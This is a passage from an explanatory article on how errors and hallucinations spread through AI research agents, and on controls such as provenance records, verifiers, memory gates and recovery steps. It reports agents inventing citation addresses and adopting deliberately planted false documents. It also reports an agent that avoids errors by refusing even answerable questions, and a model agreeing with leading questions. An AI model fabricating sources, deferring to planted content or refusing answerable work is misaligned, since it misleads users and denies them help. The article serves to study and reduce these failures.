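Hard tasks are useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting error rates don't apply to ordinary work. DeepHalluBench's 10 to 15 percent fabrication rate comes from tasks on which agents were already known to hallucinate. Selecting tasks this way can also favour some systems. In the first version, the researchers selected tasks on which Gemini had done badly, then tested Gemini and five competitors on them. In the revised version, they selected tasks using two open-source agents that weren't among those six.

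Selecting runs by their outcome can mislead even more. Who&When Pro, a collection described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failed trajectories. Each was made by inserting a single error into a successful run, and was kept only if the final answer changed from right to wrong. This is a very good way to build a test for finding the faulty step, since that step is known with certainty. But the collection can't show how often errors spread, because a survival rate must also count the discarded runs, in which the agent recovered.

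#### Errors made by the judge

A model usually decides whether each report is faulty, and its mistakes distort low rates more than high ones. Suppose the judge misses 10 percent of faulty reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. For the pump runs with the false page, it would report

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305

which is almost exactly right. For the control runs, it would report

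0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or more than three times the true rate of 2 percent. Most of the reports it flagged would be sound. A person should therefore read every flagged report from the control runs and a random sample of the rest.

Judges do far better when the question is narrow. Zhu and colleagues used a judge to check whether reports endorsed one specific false conclusion, and its verdicts matched human judgments on 99.7 percent of 300 reports. Results from Liu and colleagues show that judges are much less reliable when they have to find an unknown error in a long trajectory. Measured agreement can also be misleadingly high. Zhan and colleagues found discrepancies in 71 percent of the items they reviewed in the first round, but in only about 4 percent after three rounds of rewriting their instructions. If they reviewed the same 20 trajectories each time, the instructions may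 fit those trajectories better than new ones.

#### Agents that refuse to answer

An agent can avoid spreading errors by never answering. On DeepHalluBench's questions with short answers, the Salesforce agent correctly rejected 80 percent of those that had no answer, but it solved none of those that did. Its overall score of 40 percent was still the highest of the six agents, ahead of OpenAI's agent, which scored 28 percent both overall and on each kind of question.

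The 70 reports in the pump test that don't give 9 bar need sorting for the same reason. Some will give 6 bar, some will present both figures and explain the conflict, and some may say only that the pressure limit is unavailable. If most say the limit is unavailable even though the data sheet is in the collection, the agent has avoided the false figure but hasn't helped the technician.

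## Stopping an error from spreading

A good control removes the false 9 bar figure from the pump report without removing the correct 6 bar figure. The controls below are listed in the order they apply to a claim, from the search results to the finished report. Some can only detect that the agent misstated a page, while others can also detect that the page itself is false.

### Keeping the source with the claim

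Most later checks need to know where a claim came from, so provenance comes first. In its simplest form, the agent's note is a record with fixed fields instead of a sentence:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump's maximum operating pressure is 9 bar |
| Source | Address of the reseller's listing, with the date of retrieval |
| Passage | "Max. pressure: 9 bar" |
| Origin | Unknown |
| Conflict | The maker's data sheet gives 6 bar |
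| Status | Unresolved |

The software should copy the address, date and passage from the page it fetched, because a model that writes them itself can get them wrong. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) examined financial reports by research agents, many with built-in checks, and found that 10 to 20 percent of claims couldn't be verified from their citations. One report gave the correct price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys but cited a page that the reviewers couldn't find, even in an archive of old web pages. The page may have existed without being archived, but the model probably invented the address. Software that accepted only addresses it had fetched would have rejected an invented one.

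More elaborate systems connect the records in a graph. In *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), each source node holds an address, an excerpt and a time, and links run from the sources through the agent's reasoning to its claims. A claim's provenance path is the chain of links leading back to its sources. One proposed measure of such a system is how many minutes an expert needs to verify a claim using that path. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that analyse data or write code, linking each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it.

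Records of each claim's source need little storage, but they take up space in the context window, and each summary has to carry them over unchanged. Ordinary code can copy them more reliably than a model can. If each handover keeps a claim's source 90 percent of the time, 66 percent of claims still have one after four handovers. Raising that rate to 99 percent leaves 96 percent of claims with a source.

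There is little direct evidence that provenance reduces errors in finished reports. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), systems often record sources or tool calls but seldom link them to support for individual claims, the history of memory and messages between agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability. Even a perfect record of the 9 bar claim would only trace it back to the reseller.

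### Counting copies once

Once notes have an origin field, a program can group pages by origin and show the model one page from each group. This is safer than showing the model every page and asking it to ignore repetition, an instruction that only partly worked for Schuster and colleagues.

Counting documents that repeat the same claim as one source helps some agents more than others. In the planted-document tests by Zhu and colleagues, the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7 percent of reports when there was one false document, 61.0 percent when there were three and 58.3 percent when there were five, so even perfect counting would have made little difference to them. Gemini Deep Research's adoption rate doubled from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three, so correct counting could have helped it much more.

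A program might not have recognised those documents as copies, though, and tracing each page to its origin takes more searches. Grouping independent pages by mistake also discards genuine confirmation.

### Checking a claim before it enters the notes

An error is easiest to remove before anything depends on it. *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a research system that checks each proposed answer before adding it to a workspace shared by several agents. A program first confirms that the answer is of the right type and has evidence attached. A separate "Verifier" agent then accepts the answer only if it judges that the cited evidence supports the answer and rules out plausible alternatives. For a question about who was president when a document was signed, for example, the Verifier rejects Ronald Reagan if the signing date falls outside his time in office. The researching agent gets the objection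 and can try again a limited number of times.

The reseller's listing would pass the first judgment because it does give 9 bar. It should fail the second if the Verifier also has the data sheet, but may pass otherwise. So for a safety limit, the check must require the maker's own document instead of accepting whatever source the agent cites. Checking takes at least one more model call per claim, and often another search, even though some of the notes checked never reach the report.

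A simpler measure is to add an instruction to the user's request. Zhu and colleagues told DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified until corroborated, and to support the claims that decide the conclusion with primary sources or independent evidence. Adoption of the false conclusion fell from 60–76 percent to 37–57 percent, depending on the model. That is a large drop for a few added sentences, but the agent still adopted the false conclusion in more than a third of its reports.

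Pages retrieved late need the same check, because the agents usually adopted false documents that appeared just before the final write-up. Zhu and colleagues recommend verifying evidence every time it enters the agent's working notes and again when it enters the conclusion, though they didn't test that design.

### Reviewing without the draft

A reviewer with the draft in its context window may simply repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, addressed this by hiding the draft while the model checked its facts. The same model carries out all four steps:

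1. Write a draft answer.
2. Read the draft and write questions that would test its facts.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Rewrite the draft in the light of the answers.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft lists Hillary Clinton. The model then generates a question about where she was born, answers "Chicago", and leaves her out of the final list.

The versions of the method differ mainly in the third step. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. In the "two-step" version, the model answers the questions in a separate prompt that contains only the questions. The "factored" version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. "Factor+revise" also has the model compare each answer with the draft and mark any inconsistency before rewriting the draft.

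On short biographies written by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, hiding the draft helped, and the explicit comparison helped more:

| Version | Facts correct | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 9.3 right and 7.3 wrong facts in the average draft, and 8.8 right and 3.5 wrong after factor+revise, so most of what the method removed was false. The method lost a larger share of the right answers on lists of people by profession and birthplace. There, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38.

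Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions in the factored version, and in some examples ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim the question contained. A reviewer should therefore be asked "What is the pump's maximum operating pressure?" rather than "Is the pump's maximum operating pressure 9 bar?"

In these experiments the model had no search tool and answered only from its training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without one, the method may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering. A model that never learned the pump's limit can't supply it in step 3, even if the question reveals nothing about the draft.

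#### Successors for research agents

Later systems let the reviewer search. In *Nomad* (2026), a verifier receives the separate claims behind a finding without their citation tags, so that citations can't bias it. It has the same data and tools as the agent that made the finding. If it can't validate a claim within its step limit, the claim scores zero. *Nomad* uses models that hallucinate less for this job, even if they reason less well.

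*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang et al., 2026) tested a reviewer called DeepVerifier on research agents. The reviewer first condenses an agent's trajectory into a list of sources and the facts taken from each. It then looks for signs of 13 kinds of failure, derived from 555 errors in earlier runs. The largest group of those errors concerned finding sources. Next, DeepVerifier writes at most three narrow questions, such as whether a particular source contains a particular claim. A second agent searches for the answers, and a judge model scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

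They compared it with a judge that did no new searching and with an agent that checked the answer without first breaking the problem into questions. The published percentages correspond to 90 answers, 42 of them wrong. The last column shows how much an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Effect of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
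| Judge without new searches | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 | × 1.2 |
| Agent without narrow questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 | × 1.8 |
| DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 | × 2.8 |

Without narrow questions, the agent tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the original mistakes. DeepVerifier caught more errors, but it also rejected a fifth of the right answers, which limited the value of repeated rounds. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require browsing, accuracy rose from about 52 percent to 60.1 percent after four rounds of feedback, then slipped to about 59 percent by the tenth. Corrections became rare after the early rounds, while DeepVerifier kept turning right answers into wrong ones, so three or four rounds are enough. The tests mainly used short answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the rates may not carry over to the claims in a long report.

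A new reviewer can also find the same false page. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check DeerFlow's finished reports claim by claim, using the same model and the same search results. Adoption of the false conclusion fell to between 20 and 58 percent. Adding the earlier instruction lowered it further for two of the three models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62 percent with both measures, compared with 57 and 58 percent when they were used separately. The difference is small enough to be chance, but they suggest that the reviewer found the false documents again and accepted them. For the pump, the reviewer should start from the maker's website instead of repeating the agent's search.

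The system also needs a way to stop when the reviewer keeps objecting. Yang, Zeng and colleagues trained a small critic to treat accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, and let the system decline to answer. They gave one point for a right answer, deducted three for a wrong one and gave zero for no answer. GPT-4 scored 53.9 with the critic, 44.5 with no review and 33.7 when it criticized itself. A similar rule would probably suit a technician choosing a relief valve, since a wrong answer could do more harm than no answer.

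### Testing with tools and calculations

A program can test some claims more reliably than a model can judge them. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has a model write an answer, test it with an outside tool, write a critique based on the result, and correct the answer. The cycle repeats until the model finds no fault, the answer stops changing, or the model reaches a limit on rounds.

For factual questions, the tool was a Google search that returned up to 400 characters from the top page. With it, ChatGPT's average score for matching the reference answers rose by 7.7 points, compared with 2.3 when the model had to supply the evidence from memory. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the search results. But relying on the top page is risky when that page may be the reseller's.

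The benefits were less consistent in mathematics, where the model wrote a program and saw the result of running it. ChatGPT's score on one set of problems rose from 72.5 to 78.2 percent, but it reached 77.0 percent without seeing the result. On another set, text-davinci-003 fell from 84.0 to 80.7 percent even with the tool. The result of running a program may not show whether the program answers the right question.

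More recent verifiers compare an agent's answer with what it saw on screen. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent. The abstract it had opened gave 2.8 percent, and the verifier caught the difference. Even simple software could catch some of these errors by checking that every number and date in a sentence appears in the cited passage. For example, in one report in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an agent wrote that a British investigation of Amazon had closed in February, while the cited government page gave 3 November.

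These checks take very little compute, so an agent can run them on every claim. They don't catch the 9 bar error, because the listing contains that number. A calculation could still prevent some of the harm if the notes keep both figures. A rule that a relief valve must open at or below the lowest unresolved limit would then reject a 9 bar valve, but it would accept the valve if the notes contained only the 9 bar figure.

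### Guarding memory and messages

A gate on memory writes is a program between the agent and its memory file that rejects any note lacking a source, passage, date or status. When figures conflict, the gate should store both and mark the conflict, because if it rejected the note, the agent would not see the disagreement on its next job. OWASP's Playbook 2 lists many controls of this kind.

The closest evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who got mixed results with a filter that relied on a model's judgment. A complete record can still be false, and a model that judges its truth can make the same mistake as the agent. For important figures, the safest note may be one that points to the source, such as "The pressure limit is in the maker's data sheet at this address." The next job then needs one extra fetch to read the page again.

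#### HalluProp

In a group of agents, a control can also restrict which agents may influence the others. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, present HalluProp, which estimates each agent's risk before any agent has written anything. Its inputs are the agents' role descriptions, the user's question and a map of who sends messages to whom. A trained model estimates πᵢ, the probability that agent i will go wrong by itself, mainly from how poorly its role fits the question. It also estimates tⱼᵢ, the probability that an error passes from agent j to agent i. The total risk for agent i is

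hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) × ∏ⱼ (1 − tⱼᵢhⱼ)

The product covers every agent j that sends messages to agent i. An agent stays free of error only if it makes none itself and receives none from the others. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent risk of making an error itself and receives messages from one other agent, whose risk is 50 percent. If an error passes from the second agent to the first 40 percent of the time, the first agent's total risk is 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.28. Because messages can travel in loops, the program repeats the calculation, and three rounds were enough in the tests.

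HalluProp ranked a faulty agent as riskier than a sound one about 85 percent of the time (an AUROC of 84.6 percent). The agent it ranked riskiest was faulty in 83.9 percent of cases, but a random pick would often have been faulty too, because the other published figures imply that many groups contained two or more faulty agents.

The researchers then tried either cutting the riskiest agent's outgoing messages or making it a cautious fact-checker that verifies and corrects what the other agents write.

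| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate among the agents | 55.7% |
| GUARDIAN, the best competing method | 63.5% |
| HalluProp, riskiest agent cut off | 63.6% |
| HalluProp, riskiest agent made a fact-checker | 67.6% |

HalluProp's diagnosis took less than a second per question, while the competing methods had to run the agents first and took at least 53 seconds. Turning the agent into a checker probably worked better because the group kept the agent's contribution. But the researchers had deliberately given some agents vague or misleading roles, and replacing a bad role with a sensible one should help anyway. The comparison doesn't include an unchanged group or one where every agent received the cautious role. The tests used exam and mathematics questions and models from 2024 or earlier.

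HalluProp is better suited to finding badly configured agents than to stopping retrieved errors. It would not help much with the pump, because it makes its estimate before any agent opens the reseller's page, and the agent that reads the page may have a suitable role.

### Human review of the claims that matter

Human review is the most expensive check, and a person can't go through every claim in every report. The reviewer should therefore check the claims that the conclusion depends on, which are those without which the recommendation would no longer follow. A recommendation to use a particular pump, for example, would depend on its pressure limit but not on the year the company was founded.

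The reviewer should see the exact claim, the passage, the origin and any conflicting figure. With only the finished report, the reviewer would have to repeat much of the research. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* suggests that even with this information, human reviewers would probably have overlooked the 6.2 percent error. OWASP warns that reviewers also start to approve without reading when requests pile up. Asking them to enter the figure from the original document, instead of clicking "approve", makes it harder to skip the reading.

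### Recovering from an error

Correcting a false claim is rarely enough, because the conclusions the agent drew from it are still in the context window. Lu and colleagues inserted corrections, which reversed only 22.5 percent of the hallucinated outcomes.

Recovery works better as a series of deletions followed by a restart:

1. Find the first false claim and the page or step that produced it.
2. List everything that depends on it. Start with the false claim, add every note, search, message or conclusion that used it, then add whatever used those. Stop when a pass adds nothing new.
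3. Delete the listed items from the notes, the plan, the memory files and other agents' instructions. Keep a copy in a log that the agents can't read.
4. Restore the last saved state from before the false claim entered the notes.
5. Exclude the false page from the search results, add the correct figure with its source, and run the agent again from there.
6. Tell anyone who received the report.

The second step depends on provenance. Without it, an operator can search the files for "9 bar" but will miss a sentence that says the pump can withstand a 90-metre column of water. The list should also include true statements that the agent looked up only because of the false one, such as the opening pressure of a 9 bar valve.

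Deleting the false pressure value can't restore the searches the agent skipped because it considered the pressure settled, so the agent has to run again. Suppose it noted 9 bar at step 12 of a 40-step run, and the last state saved before the error is from step 10. The agent must then repeat 30 steps, about three-quarters of the original work. Saving more often would reduce the repeated work only slightly, because the error came early. Catching the error at step 12 would have avoided far more of it.

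### Where to spend the checking budget

Suppose an agent takes 100 notes and uses 60 of them as claims in its report. Eight of those claims carry the conclusion. A team can check everything or only what matters, and it can do so during note-taking or just before publication. All the figures in this example are invented:

- Each note has a 10 percent chance of being wrong.
- A check costs $4. It catches 80 percent of errors during note-taking but only 50 percent before publication, when other text in the report appears to support them.
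- Repairing an error costs $2, or $30 if it is in one of the eight claims and the agent has to repeat part of the run.
- A missed error costs $500 in one of the eight claims and $10 in any other.

During note-taking, the team doesn't know exactly which eight claims will matter, so it checks 20 likely notes, such as every pressure and temperature limit. In this example, the 20 include all eight, and the other 12 never reach the report.

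| What the team checks | Checks | Repairs | Missed errors | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $452 | $452 |
| All 60 claims, before publication | $240 | $17 | $226 | $483 |
| The eight claims, before publication | $32 | $12 | $252 | $296 |
| All 100 notes, during note-taking | $400 | $16 | $90 | $506 |
| The 20 likely notes, during note-taking | $80 | $3 | $132 | $215 |

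Checking every claim costs more than checking none, because most of the money goes to checking claims that do little harm when wrong. Checking the other 52 claims before publication would save money only if a missed error in one of them cost more than $82.

The best time to check is less certain. If the check before publication caught more than about 71 percent of errors, waiting would be better, because the team would by then know which eight claims to check. An early check also misses any claim the team failed to flag, and a note can change between that check and the report.

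The team could check the 20 notes early and the eight claims again before publication. If the second check caught half of the errors the first one missed, the expected total would be about $210, only slightly less than the $215 for the early check alone. If it missed the same errors as the first, the extra $32 would be wasted. But if a missed error in one of the eight claims cost $5,000, as it might if a pump casing burst, a second check that caught half of the missed errors would lower the expected total from about $935 to $570.
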